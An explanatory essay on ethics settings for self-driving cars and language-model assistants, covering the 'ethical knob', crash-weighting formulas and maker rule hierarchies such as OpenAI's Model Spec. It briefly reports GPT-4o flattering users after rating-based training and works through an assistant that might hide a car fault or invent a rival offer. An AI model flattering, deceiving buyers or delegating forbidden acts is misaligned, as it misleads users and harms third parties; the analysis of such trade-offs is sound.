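# User-adjustable ethics settings for cars and AI assistants, and the risk that selfish settings become the norm

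## What an ethics setting is, and who might control it

An ethics setting is a control that fixes how a machine acting for someone weighs that person's interests against other people's. The idea comes from the debate over self-driving cars, where engineers have to write software for unavoidable crashes, but it also applies to AI assistants that shop, book and negotiate for their users. The usual example is the tunnel case, which the philosopher Jason Millar put to readers of the robotics website Robohub in *An ethical dilemma* (2014). A self-driving car is carrying one passenger along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. Just before the entrance, a child tries to run across, trips, and blocks the lane. The car cannot stop in time. It can drive on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger.

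A human driver in that position might not be able to explain afterwards what they did. Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* contrasts drivers, who make such decisions by instinct and temperament, with programmers, who have to spell theirs out. (The trolley problem is the puzzle of whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.) The philosopher Patrick Lin, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Your Car May Be Programmed to Kill You*, sees a clear difference between pedestrians dying because of a driver's bad reflex and dying because somebody programmed the car to put them at greater risk.

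A self-driving car's response to an emergency is set in advance, even if nobody planned for that particular emergency. A car without a rule for tunnels will follow a more general one, such as braking hard and holding its lane, and in the tunnel case the car would hit and kill the child. Handing control back to the passenger does not help either, since, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* notes, there may be no time to react. Advance programming may also affect legal responsibility. The law may excuse a driver who stays on course and lets several people die when swerving would have meant actively killing one. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, three legal scholars at Bologna, argue that this excuse does not apply to a self-driving car, because somebody decides its behaviour long before the accident, which makes staying on course as much a choice as swerving.

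### What the control adjusts

*Here's a Terrible Idea* (Lin, 2014) uses the phrase "ethics setting" and gives some examples of what customers might pick. One customer wants the car to "jealously value his life over all others". This is a selfish setting, which puts the owner first however much it harms others. Another wants the car to count every life the same and minimise harm overall, which is a harm-minimising setting. A third wants to keep her own legal liability and costs as low as possible. Her setting is harder to classify because it also serves only her, but it may protect strangers rather well wherever injuring them is expensive.

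An ethics setting lets somebody adjust how much the owner counts relative to everyone else in the car's objective function, the formula that scores possible actions. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes how a designer lists the car's goals (arrive quickly, use little fuel, avoid accidents, do the least harm when an accident is unavoidable), sets how much each counts against the others, and then programs or trains the car to do as well as it can on the total. The car has these weights even if nobody outside the company can change them. The owner here is the person the car or assistant acts for, whether buyer, passenger or user. The maker is the company that builds it and decides which settings exist.

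An owner's freedom also depends on the default and the floor. The default is the setting a car or assistant has when the owner changes nothing. Somebody has to pick it even where owners may choose any setting, because the car has to leave the factory with one. The floor is the lowest concern for others that the maker or the law lets an owner select. On a dial running from "passenger first" to "others first", a maker might set the default at the midpoint and the floor at the quarter mark, blocking the most selfish quarter of the settings. Contissa and colleagues wanted a floor like this, and left each legal system to fix "the threshold for acceptable selfishness".

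### Who could hold it

Millar used the tunnel case mainly to separate how the car should react from who should decide. He explained in Queen's University's *The ethics of driverless cars* that the case is useful because it raises a design question. The car will respond in some programmed way, so someone has to choose that response beforehand. His candidates were users, designers and policymakers.

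If owners decide, each has a personal ethics setting. They could choose it at the dealer's, from cars that makers have preset differently, or with a control inside the car. Contissa and colleagues prefer the control because an owner's wishes change. Someone who would accept a good deal of risk when driving alone may want a different setting with a child on board. Contissa and colleagues also call the choice a "burden", which seems right, since people must decide in advance whose death they would accept.

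If manufacturers choose the setting, every car of a given model behaves alike, and Contissa and colleagues expect market pressure to push that behaviour towards protecting passengers, because passengers buy or rent the cars. If a public authority chooses it, one mandatory ethics setting applies to all cars. They worry that many people would then refuse to ride in a car that gives them no more weight than a stranger, and would keep driving themselves, at greater risk to everybody. Both forecasts are based on reasoning about buyers' incentives and survey answers from 2015, not on sales figures.

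The candidates do not exclude one another. A legislature could set the floor, a maker the default, and an owner the position in between.

Thoma argues that who decides matters even among people who share the same values. She distinguishes low-level agents, such as individual users, from high-level agents, such as designers and regulators, who control the behaviour of many machines at once. Suppose a rescue centre can send its only team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has an even chance of saving three and otherwise saves nobody. Many people facing this choice once would take the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But if one rule covers a thousand such choices, always taking the certain rescue saves 1,000 people, while always gambling saves about 1,500. A regulator setting that rule has good reason to gamble.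 So an owner and a regulator could agree that all lives count equally and still want different software.

Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) reports a reader poll on who should decide in the tunnel case. The passenger was chosen by 44 per cent, lawmakers by 33 per cent, and makers or designers by 12 per cent. No respondent aged 45 or over chose lawmakers. The poll drew 113 volunteers, 93 of them men, so it is weak evidence of what the public thinks. Lin's article cites the 44 and 12 per cent figures as a reason a maker might have for giving customers what they want, but a third of respondents preferred lawmakers and no option had a majority.

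A maker could also offer no ethics setting at all. The car would follow ordinary driving rules (slow down where the view is poor, brake early, keep to the lane), with nothing that weighs the passenger against other people. Much of the support for this option comes from impatience with the tunnel case and similar dilemmas. *The folly of trolleys*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, treats the arrival of the trolley problem as close to a "death knell" for serious discussion of the ethics of self-driving cars. Another common complaint is that such crashes will hardly ever happen. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) calls a complaint of this type the "Not Going to Happen Argument" and rejects it, along with three other arguments that trolley cases have little or no relevance to cars.

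The most practical reply comes from Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the 2015 surveys. In the Prospect article he grants that people dismiss the dilemmas as extremely rare, but answers that they stand for trade-offs in ordinary driving, such as where a car sits in its lane or how aggressively it overtakes, which shift risk among cyclists, passengers and pedestrians. A car that gives a cyclist more room, for example, moves closer to the oncoming traffic. His answer seems to hold, and it means that a car with no ethics setting still has a built-in trade-off, which the maker picked, perhaps without writing it down as a choice between people. So in practice the fourth option comes close to control by the maker.

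### How the proposal developed

The suggestion that owners should choose is slightly older than the tunnel case. Anders Sandberg and Heather Bradshaw-Martin, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made it in the abstract of a keynote talk for a conference in Pilsen in November 2013, which Romportl, Ircing and colleagues (2013) printed in the proceedings, *Beyond AI*. They argued that cars would have to make decisions that count as moral decisions when a human makes them. Since the cars would not be moral agents, they called them "moral proxies", machines that carry out somebody else's moral decisions. They saw advantages in keeping responsibility as close to the user as possible. They therefore proposed that makers design vehicles with different ethical profiles, "within limits", and that users choose the one nearest their own settled convictions. The attraction was that people would not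 have to settle their disagreements about the right action first.

In 2014 the idea reached a wider public and divided opinion. Millar argued in June that carmakers should often leave tunnel-like choices to the person in the car, as doctors leave decisions about treatment to the patient. In August Lin called adjustable settings a terrible idea, while The Conversation's *Self-driving cars need ‘adjustable ethics’ set by owners* recommended them as a way to move liability from the maker to the owner. The article also predicted that people would want a say in how the car behaves "both in an emergency and in general", which covers far more than tunnel-like choices.

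Gogoll and Müller introduced the terms "personal" and "mandatory" ethics setting in an article published online in 2016. They favored a mandatory setting, arguing that individual choice would trap owners in a prisoner's dilemma. In 2017, Contissa and colleagues described a device for personal settings, the "ethical knob". It has altruistic, impartial and egoistic positions, and a more fine-grained version lets passengers assign a number to the value of their own life relative to a stranger's.

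### The prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons

The name "prisoner's dilemma" comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. The same structure can arise when AI assistants negotiate. Suppose two freelancers have won a job together and let their assistants agree on how to divide the work and pay. Each freelancer has chosen either a considerate or a selfish setting. A considerate assistant is open about what its owner needs and concedes points that matter little to the owner. A selfish one hides its owner's needs and pushes for more. Game theorists label the four possible results T, R, P and S, for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff. The table shows what one freelancer gets in each case, using invented numbers.

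| | The other's assistant is considerate | The other's assistant is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Own assistant is considerate** | R = 3 (a good deal, quickly) | S = 0 (exploited) |
| **Own assistant is selfish** | T = 5 (exploits the other) | P = 1 (a long quarrel, a poor deal) |

A selfish setting brings 5 instead of 3 if the other assistant is considerate, and 1 instead of 0 if the other is selfish. The selfish setting is therefore better in either case. The other freelancer can reason the same way, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Any numbers will produce this result as long as T > R > P > S, but not every conflict of interest has this ordering. If cheating a considerate partner brought less than dealing fairly with one (R > T), a considerate setting would be the best reply to another considerate setting, and two considerate owners would have no reason to change.

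The tragedy of the commons extends the problem to many people and a shared resource. In the traditional example, herders share a pasture, and each gains the whole value of an extra cow while all of them share the damage to the grass. In a modern version, ten households share a few car chargers, and an assistant books slots for each household. Whatever the others do, a household gains 1 by holding a spare slot in case plans change, and each of the other nine loses 0.2. If all ten do this, each gains 1 and loses 1.8, ending up 0.8 worse off than if nobody had. No household is doing anything outrageous, and one that stops on its own gives up its 1 and still loses the 1.8 that the others impose.

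In a social dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all do. According to Thoma, crash settings for self-driving cars may be one, of the kind Gogoll and Müller described. She thinks emissions are another, and potentially more consequential, because every car that hurries burns a little more fuel. A mandatory fuel-efficient driving style could solve that problem.

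### From cars to assistants

The fuel example is a better guide to AI assistants than the tunnel case. "AI assistant" now usually means software that runs on a language model and carries out errands for its owner. Such an assistant can hold tables at three restaurants and cancel two at the last minute, tell a seller about a cheaper offer that does not exist, or buy six tickets when the owner will probably need four. Each of these helps the owner a little and leaves somebody else worse off. The stakes in any single case are small, but an assistant that negotiates, buys, books and draws on shared resources will have to decide several times a day how much weight to give other people's interests, whereas a car may never face a tunnel case.

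Thoma's chapter also covers trading agents in financial markets and "nursebots" that have to weigh the chance of saving a patient against the burden of calling a human nurse. For all of these, we can ask whether the owner, the maker or an authority should control the setting, and what its default and floor should be. But an assistant can usually stop and ask its owner before it acts, while the car in the tunnel example has no time to consult anyone. That weakens the case for fixing everything in advance, though perhaps not by much, because an owner who has to approve every booking might as well make the bookings. Millar conceded something similar even for cars, where asking for the driver's input in every scenario would create "unreasonable barriers to design". An assistant therefore needs standing instructions on how far to favour its owner and when to check with them, and somebody has to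 write these before it starts work.

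## How the ethical knob turns a preference into a driving decision

Contissa and colleagues first work out what a car would do with the three-position version of their knob, and then add probabilities.

### Three positions, three crashes

In the altruistic position, the car always sacrifices its own passengers to save other people. In the egoistic position, it always sacrifices other people to save its passengers, and Contissa and colleagues suggest that this protection could extend to the passenger's family. In the impartial position, the car minimises harm by taking the option with the fewest deaths. If the numbers are equal, it follows a preset preference or picks at random.

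"The Ethical Knob" applies the knob's positions to three crashes from a 2016 article by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. In the first, the car will kill several pedestrians if it stays on course and one passer-by if it swerves. In the second, staying on course kills one pedestrian and swerving kills the passenger. In the third, staying on course kills several pedestrians and swerving kills the passenger. The table shows who dies.

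| Crash | Altruistic | Impartial | Egoistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians or one passer-by | The passer-by | The passer-by | The passer-by |
| One pedestrian or the passenger | The passenger | Either (preset or random) | The pedestrian |
| Several pedestrians or the passenger | The passenger | The passenger | The pedestrians |

The knob only sets how much the passenger counts relative to everyone else. The passenger is in no danger in the first crash, so the knob makes no difference and the car minimises deaths among the pedestrians and the passer-by.

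The altruistic and impartial positions differ only in the second crash, but they would differ more in a full car. An altruistic car with four people on board would kill all four to save one pedestrian, which most people who picked that position probably wouldn't intend.

### Adding probabilities

On a real road nobody knows beforehand who will die. Swerving into a wall might kill the passenger or only bruise her shoulder. The second version of the knob can therefore be set to any value x from 0 to 1, which gives the passenger's life weight x and a third party's life weight 1 − x. For each option, the car multiplies the weight of the person it would endanger by that person's probability of dying. Contissa and colleagues call this product the expected disutility, and the car takes the option where it is smaller.

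Suppose x = 0.6, so the passenger values her own life 1.5 times as much as a stranger's. Swerving would kill her with probability 0.5, and going straight would kill a pedestrian with probability 0.9. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, going straight would score 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and the car would stay on course. An impartial car would still swerve, since 0.5 is less than 0.7.

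A general rule follows. Call the passenger's risk from swerving p and the third party's risk from going straight q. The car swerves when

x × p < (1 − x) × q, or equivalently x/(1 − x) < q/p.

The left side of the second inequality is the weight of the passenger's life relative to a stranger's, and the right side is the stranger's risk relative to the passenger's. In the first example the stranger's risk is 1.8 times the passenger's, so the car swerves at every setting below about x = 0.64. In the second it is 1.4 times, so the car swerves only below about 0.58.

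The knob has no effect when only third parties are in danger, because the weight 1 − x multiplies both options and cancels. The exception is x = 1, where both products are zero and the formula ranks killing one person and killing five equally. A fully egoistic car would need an extra rule for such a crash, and Contissa and colleagues in effect supply one by having the car minimise deaths.

A high value of x can make the car kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a small risk. In their slides, Contissa and colleagues compare two passengers with different settings. Each faces a 10 per cent risk if the car swerves, while the pedestrian will certainly die if it goes straight. At x = 0.6, swerving scores 0.06 and going straight scores 0.40, so the car takes the lower-scoring option and swerves. At x = 0.95, swerving scores 0.095 and going straight scores 0.05, so the car goes straight and kills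 the pedestrian.

Their most extreme passenger values her life 99 times as much as a stranger's, so x = 0.99. Swerving has a 2 per cent chance of killing her, and going straight would certainly kill someone else. Swerving scores 0.0198 and going straight scores 0.01, so the car takes the lower score and goes straight. Over a hundred such emergencies, cars on this setting would kill a hundred strangers to spare about two passengers.

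The switching rule can also turn a legal judgement about such cases into an upper limit on x. If the law required a car to accept any risk to its passenger below 10 per cent to save a stranger from certain death, the highest permissible x would be 10/11, or about 0.91.

### Groups, and a rival rule

When more than two people are involved, the car multiplies each product by the number of people at risk. Contissa and colleagues keep x = 0.6 and the original risks, but put four passengers in the car and two third parties in front of it. Swerving now scores 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 and going straight scores 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, so the car goes straight, whereas it swerved in the one-against-one case. Selfishness doesn't cause this change, because an impartial car would also go straight, with 2 expected deaths from swerving and 1.8 from going straight.

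Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) proposes an alternative to adding up expected deaths. Its algorithm estimates each person's probability of survival under each available action, then picks the action whose lowest survival probability is highest. This rule, called maximin, comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people who did not know which place in society they would occupy would agree to make the worst-off position as good as possible.

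Contissa and colleagues test this on a car that can go straight and kill one pedestrian with probability 0.9, or swerve and kill each of three passers-by with probability 0.6. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the car goes straight and 1.8 if it swerves, so a car that minimises expected deaths goes straight. Under Leben's rule, only the risk to the person in most danger counts. That risk is 0.9 if the car goes straight and 0.6 if it swerves, so the car swerves.

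They find this counterintuitive, and their main objection uses Rawls's own veil of ignorance. A person who did not know which of the four she would be would face an average risk of 0.9/4 = 0.225 if the car went straight and 1.8/4 = 0.45 if it swerved. The paper gives the second figure as 0.5, but the error doesn't affect the argument, because swerving still doubles her risk. They add that a victim who dies is hardly better off for having faced a 0.6 risk rather than a 0.9 risk.

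Leben could reply that the objection assumes people behind the veil of ignorance would treat the four places as equally likely and minimise their average risk, and that Rawls denied they would reason this way. But larger numbers make Leben's rule harder to defend. If going straight put one person at a 0.61 risk of death and swerving put a thousand people at 0.60 each, the car would have to swerve, even though swerving would lead to about 600 expected deaths and going straight to fewer than one. *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) also rejects the rule.

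When deaths are certain, the two rules usually agree. In the crash with several pedestrians and one passenger, somebody dies either way, so the worst-off person fares equally badly in both outcomes. Contissa and colleagues note that Leben's rule breaks such ties by comparing the second worst-off person in each outcome, so a car following it would sacrifice the passenger, as an impartial car would.

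They are more sympathetic to maximin when injuries differ in severity. Suppose going straight would certainly paralyse one pedestrian's legs, a harm they put at 0.6 of a death, while swerving would certainly make three passers-by lose one leg each, at 0.3 apiece. Going straight does less total harm (0.6 against 0.9), yet one might prefer to swerve so that no single person bears the worst injury. They call this conclusion "very debatable".

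### The same preference on other scales

The knob position x sets the weight on others, α = (1 − x)/x, which is how much a unit of harm to someone else counts relative to the same harm to the owner. The switching rule is then to swerve when p is less than α × q. If the stranger is certain to die unless the car swerves, α is the greatest risk of death the car will accept for its passenger.

Robotics researchers often use a third scale, social value orientation, which psychologists developed to describe how people divide resources between themselves and others. *RACE-SM* (2024), a study of cars merging onto a motorway, traces the ring-shaped model behind it to Griesinger and colleagues. A person's orientation is an angle φ on the ring. In *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022), a car that meets a pedestrian maximises

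cos φ × (its own payoff) + sin φ × (the pedestrian's payoff).

Dividing both weights by cos φ gives the car a weight of 1 and the pedestrian a weight of tan φ, so tan φ equals α.

| Knob position x | Weight on others α | Angle φ | Passenger risk the car accepts to save one stranger from certain death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No finite value | 90° | Any |
| 0.5 | 1 | 45° | Anything short of certain death |
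| 0.6 | 0.67 | 33.7° | Up to 67% |
| 0.95 | 0.053 | 3.0° | Up to 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.6° | Up to 1.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0° | None |

*Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving* (2024) calls 0° egoistic, 45° prosocial and 90° altruistic, so its "prosocial" setting is the same as the knob's "impartial" setting.

These researchers generally set the angle themselves and look at how traffic behaves. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021), the aim is for a vehicle to merge smoothly onto a highway while all the vehicles together travel as far as possible without colliding. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) reports that an angle between the two extremes gives the best social outcome. This is some evidence that more altruism isn't always better, at least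 in simulated merging. But the payoffs there are things like distance travelled, so we can learn little from the best angle for merging about the right x for a fatal crash.

The angle can also describe human drivers. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) found that taking other drivers' social preferences into account cut a car's errors in predicting their trajectories by 25 per cent.

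### Letting the car work out the setting

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor also simulated how knob positions would change with experience. Their slides describe 1,000 cars that started from random positions and went through 1,000 rounds of accidents. Each choice carried a penalty, which could stand for a fine, a higher insurance premium or a bad conscience. The population moved quickly to egoism when the penalty was low and became altruistic when it was high. They present these results as preliminary.

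In *A genetic approach to the Ethical Knob* (2020), Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues had the car learn the value of its own knob, aiming for a trade-off between the passengers' preferences and social values. They used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It starts with a population of random candidates, scores each one, breeds new candidates from the best and repeats. Each candidate here is a neural network representing one car.

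CartaBinaria's *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, a set of student notes on a lecture by Andrea Loreggia, one of the co-authors, gives more detail, though second-hand. According to the notes, the knob now records the car's own assessment of how much the people inside and outside matter in the situation at hand, instead of the passenger's moral attitude. The network takes in the number of pedestrians, how badly the car might hurt them, the risk to the passengers if it swerves, and the attitude the passenger selected.

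The scoring compares each car with the average. A car that swerves when the average car would have gone straight earns a reward, and one that goes straight when the average car would have swerved gets a penalty. So the same act can earn more among selfish cars than among considerate ones. According to another set of notes from CartaBinaria, the team also counted victims, comparing the evolved cars with one that always minimised deaths, one that always took the highest-scoring action and one that always maximised deaths. The team concluded that cars converge on socially valuable behaviour if the sanctions and rewards are right.

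That conclusion is plausible, but it mostly shifts control to whoever writes the scoring function, who decides how much the passenger's attitude counts among several inputs. The result is closer to a setting chosen by the maker or a public authority than to the personal setting proposed in 2017.

### Uncertain risks and ordinary driving

Both versions need probabilities of death, which a car cannot measure directly and has to calculate from several uncertain estimates. Suppose the car estimates an 80 per cent chance that a shape by the road is a pedestrian, a 50 per cent chance that she will step out, and a 60 per cent chance that a collision would kill her. Multiplying these gives a 24 per cent risk of death. If each estimate should have been a fifth higher, the true risk is about 41 per cent.

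Errors of this size matter a lot near the switching point. In the example with x = 0.6, raising the passenger's risk from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the two options score the same. Such errors matter much less when the risks are very unequal. If the passenger's true risk is between 1 and 4 per cent and the stranger's is between 50 and 100 per cent, the stranger's risk is at least 12.5 times the passenger's, and every setting up to about x = 0.92 leads to the same decision. So a car could act sensibly on rough estimates in many emergencies, but the difference between x = 0.60 and x = 0.62 would mean very little.

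The formula would also penalise people for protecting themselves, and better sensors would not fix this. A car that had to hit one of two motorcyclists would pick the one wearing a helmet, because a helmet lowers the rider's risk of dying.

A different objection is that the weight matters most in everyday driving. Goodall (2014) points out in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* that driving always carries some risk, and that a car may have to decide whether to expose its passengers to a small risk to spare other road users an equal or greater one. Cars make this trade-off in the everyday choices that Rahwan pointed to, such as lane position, which come up far more often than tunnel cases. Tesla's driving profiles already let the driver influence such choices by setting how assertively the car drives.

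The knob's formula extends to such choices if p is the risk that a manoeuvre adds for the passenger and q is the risk that it removes from others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car overtaking a cyclist can leave an extra half metre. This moves the car closer to oncoming traffic, which adds 1 in 100 million to the passenger's risk of death, but it takes 2 in 100 million off the cyclist's. Cars with x below two-thirds leave the extra space, and cars with x = 0.7 do not. Nobody in the car would see a single overtaking as a moral decision, but over a billion of them, leaving the space would lead to 10 more passenger deaths and 20 fewer cyclist deaths.

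Even an impartial setting can spread routine risk unfairly. A car driving between a lorry and a small car reduces total harm by keeping nearer the small car, since hitting the lorry would probably be worse. But the people in the small car then bear extra risk on every such trip without having been asked. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have tried to address this unfairness with a planner, described in IoT World Today's *Ethical Algorithm Developed for Self-Driving Vehicles*, that compares the risks of thousands of possible movements in a fraction of a second. Its principles include minimising risk and giving priority to those who would be worst affected in a collision, so it combines the two rules that Contissa and colleagues contrast.

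People may also want different weights for routine risk and for emergencies. Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl replaced the usual dilemmas with choices about risk, and found that participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. According to Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving*, participants chose how much distance a car should keep from the vehicles on either side. They moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it, even when they imagined themselves as the passenger. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that people are less selfish about small risks than about certain death.

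The switching rule depends only on the ratio of the two risks, so a passenger whose car accepts an extra 1 in 100 million risk of death to spare a cyclist a 2 in 100 million risk must also accept a 50 per cent chance of death to save a stranger from certain death. Plenty of people would accept the first trade but refuse the second, and no single knob setting allows both choices. To respect both, a car would need one weight for ordinary driving and another for emergencies, or a weight that changes with the size of the risk.

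## How an owner sets a language-model assistant's concern for others

A car fitted with the ethical knob would store the weight it gives its passenger as a number in its software. An AI assistant has no such number, and its owner tells it what to do in words. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write text of its own. An instruction like "Get a good price, but be decent about it" is a kind of setting, and the assistant has to work out what it means for the email it is about to write. The company that made the model has already trained it and written rules for it, and the company whose app the owner uses may have added instructions too.

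### The layers and what each can override

Owners can't see or change the training. Makers refine a model by rewarding the kinds of answer they want, but those rewards can conflict with their own written rules. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively, which OpenAI's rules discouraged. According to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such rules, OpenAI traced the problem to changes that included a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An assistant that negotiates could develop a similar problem. Its owner rates its work and the other party doesn't, so training on ratings would tend to make it favour the owner, regardless of the rules.

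The maker's written rules come next. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits, developers (the companies that build apps on its models) direct their apps within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. A marketplace for second-hand cars could therefore instruct its selling assistant to list every known fault, and a seller using the marketplace would have to accept this.

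Whether users can change a rule depends on its level. In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) separated root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found this hierarchy basically unchanged. Root-level instructions can come only from the Spec itself. A user can switch off a user-level principle by explicitly saying so, while context alone can override a guideline.

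The owner's layer includes what the assistant remembers as well as what the owner types today. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the new Spec in which the model helps someone compare job offers. It may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states these assumptions and lets the person correct them. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives another example, in which someone has asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate fondant, the model should check once and then place the order. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask.

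So the assistant interprets a stored preference afresh each time, more like a remark than a fixed setting. An owner who told it in March to drive a hard bargain with a car dealer probably doesn't want it to treat a neighbour buying a pram in June the same way. A numerical weight would apply to the neighbour automatically. An assistant that follows the sweets example should notice the difference, but the owner then has to rely on its judgement about which occasions are alike.

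Companies that use software agents can also write such instructions in a text file, often called AGENTS.md, that sits with the project's code and that many coding agents read. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes these files as a possible place for ethical instructions and constraints. It also points out how much an agent decides when nobody has written any. An agent that adds a feature to an app also decides how long the app keeps people's data, whether personal details end up in the logs, and whether the new screen works for blind users. The developer who approves the change may not notice these decisions, and the app's users, who are affected by them, have no part in the conversation.

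### What makers let an owner ask for

An owner seems able to tell an OpenAI model to favour them at someone else's expense, within limits. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and the assistant's job is to help the people it works for. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says OpenAI doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey according to their own view of what is good for society, because that would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The argument for letting car owners choose is similar, but here a maker is using it to explain its own restraint.

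The five values in the new Spec include care and minimising harm, which both concern other people. Care, as Newsroom America summarises it, means that the model should consider the situation of the people its work affects, keep to the social and professional norms that apply, and work reliably. Minimising harm includes taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. But much of this protection is a default. For example, the model should control and communicate side effects, meaning the effects of its actions beyond the task itself. OpenAI has moved this principle from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz is sad about the move, though he passes on the opinion of Opus, an AI model, that it changes nothing in practice because of what users could already do. He also regrets that OpenAI cut back a section called "Love humanity" as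 part of retiring its style guidance, since he doesn't regard loving humanity as a matter of style.

The root-level rules are the floor. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI left its red-line principles unchanged, but now describes the root level's purpose with more emphasis on exposing private information and breaking the law, and less on physical harm. OpenAI has also closed some ways around the rules. For instance, the model shouldn't delegate a forbidden act to another agent, and it should treat side effects as real even if somebody describes the task as a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

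Other makers take a similar approach, with different emphases. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) summarises their policies as of November 2026. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude combines non-negotiable "hard constraints" with behaviour that users and operators (Anthropic's term for the companies that deploy Claude) can adjust. xAI's acceptable use policy emphasises user control, subject to legal, safety and other guardrails. Google lets developers vary how strictly its Gemini models filter harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but always blocks certain core harms.

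Google's filters have little to do with ethics settings because they govern what the model may write about. Loosening them all wouldn't make the assistant haggle harder. Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly in how they handle requests above the minimum standard. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. When an owner asks for something shabby but legal, the response may therefore depend more on the model's judgement with Claude and more on the exact level of a rule with OpenAI's models. xAI seems to leave the most to the user, but its short acceptable use policy barely covers how an assistant should treat a stranger when its owner hasn't given instructions.

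The makers of assistants set these floors by prohibiting particular acts, whereas the floor Contissa and colleagues had in mind for cars would limit how selfishly the knob could be set, to a maximum of about x = 0.91 in the earlier example. An assistant that avoids the prohibited acts can still give other people no weight in anything else it does.

### Three ways to sell a used car

Suppose an owner asks an assistant to sell a car and mentions that the gearbox is wearing out. An interested buyer hasn't noticed. The assistant has to decide whether to tell her, how far to push the price, and whether to claim that somebody else has made an offer. The numbers below are invented on the assumption that the seller never hears from the buyer again.

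If the assistant keeps quiet about the gearbox, the seller gets £900 more. The buyer loses that £900 and another £600, because the gearbox fails on a motorway and the repair is more expensive than it would have been. An assistant that gives the buyer's losses a weight of α keeps quiet if 900 > α × 1,500, which is true when α is below 0.6.

The invented offer adds £300 to the price if the buyer stays, but there is a one in five chance that she walks away. If she does, the seller loses £400 and she loses £600 compared with the sale they would otherwise have made. On average the seller gains 0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 400 = £160, and the buyer loses 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 600 = £360. If α is the weight the assistant gives the buyer's losses, it bluffs when 160 > α × 360, which means when α is below about 0.44.

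Ordinary haggling is simpler because every extra pound the seller gets is a pound the buyer pays. If α is the weight given to the buyer's loss, the weighted gain from each extra pound is 1 − α, which is positive for any α below 1.

| | Buyer counts for nothing (α = 0) | Buyer counts half (α = 0.5) | Buyer counts equally (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn gearbox | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | Tells her |
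| Price | As high as she will go | As high as she will go | Indifferent between prices |
| Invented rival offer | Makes one up | Doesn't | Doesn't |

The results in the middle column are odd. An assistant that counts the buyer's losses at half the owner's won't bluff about another offer, but it will let her drive away with a failing gearbox. It also charges her the most she will pay, as the selfish assistant does. At the other end, an impartial assistant has no preference about the price and would need a further rule, such as splitting the difference, before it could negotiate.

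People who ask an assistant to "look after me, but be fair" almost certainly expect it to haggle, mention the gearbox and tell no lies. With these numbers, any α between 0.6 and 1 produces that behaviour. But if the late repair cost the buyer only an extra £50, α would have to be above about 0.95 for the assistant to mention the gearbox, though most people's idea of fairness wouldn't have changed. Ordinary language carries norms about what sellers owe buyers that don't depend on the repair bill. This gives an assistant instructed in words one advantage over a car with a knob, provided that it interprets the words as most people would.

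The maker also sets a minimum standard that the owner's setting can't lower. Clubic describes a case from the new Spec that resembles the invented offer. A user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, and customer service says that only bereaved travellers qualify. The model must not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. By the same reasoning, an assistant told to get its owner the best price by any means shouldn't invent a rival bidder, and the rule on delegation should stop it from getting a second agent to pose as one.

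An owner might also order a specific lie, such as "Tell her I've had another offer of £5,500." Explicit orders can override user-level principles, so the assistant's response depends on the level of the rule against lying and on whether the lie would break the law. In many countries, a false statement about the gearbox would be legally riskier for a seller than an invented offer, so the assistant's limits may well be stricter for the gearbox.

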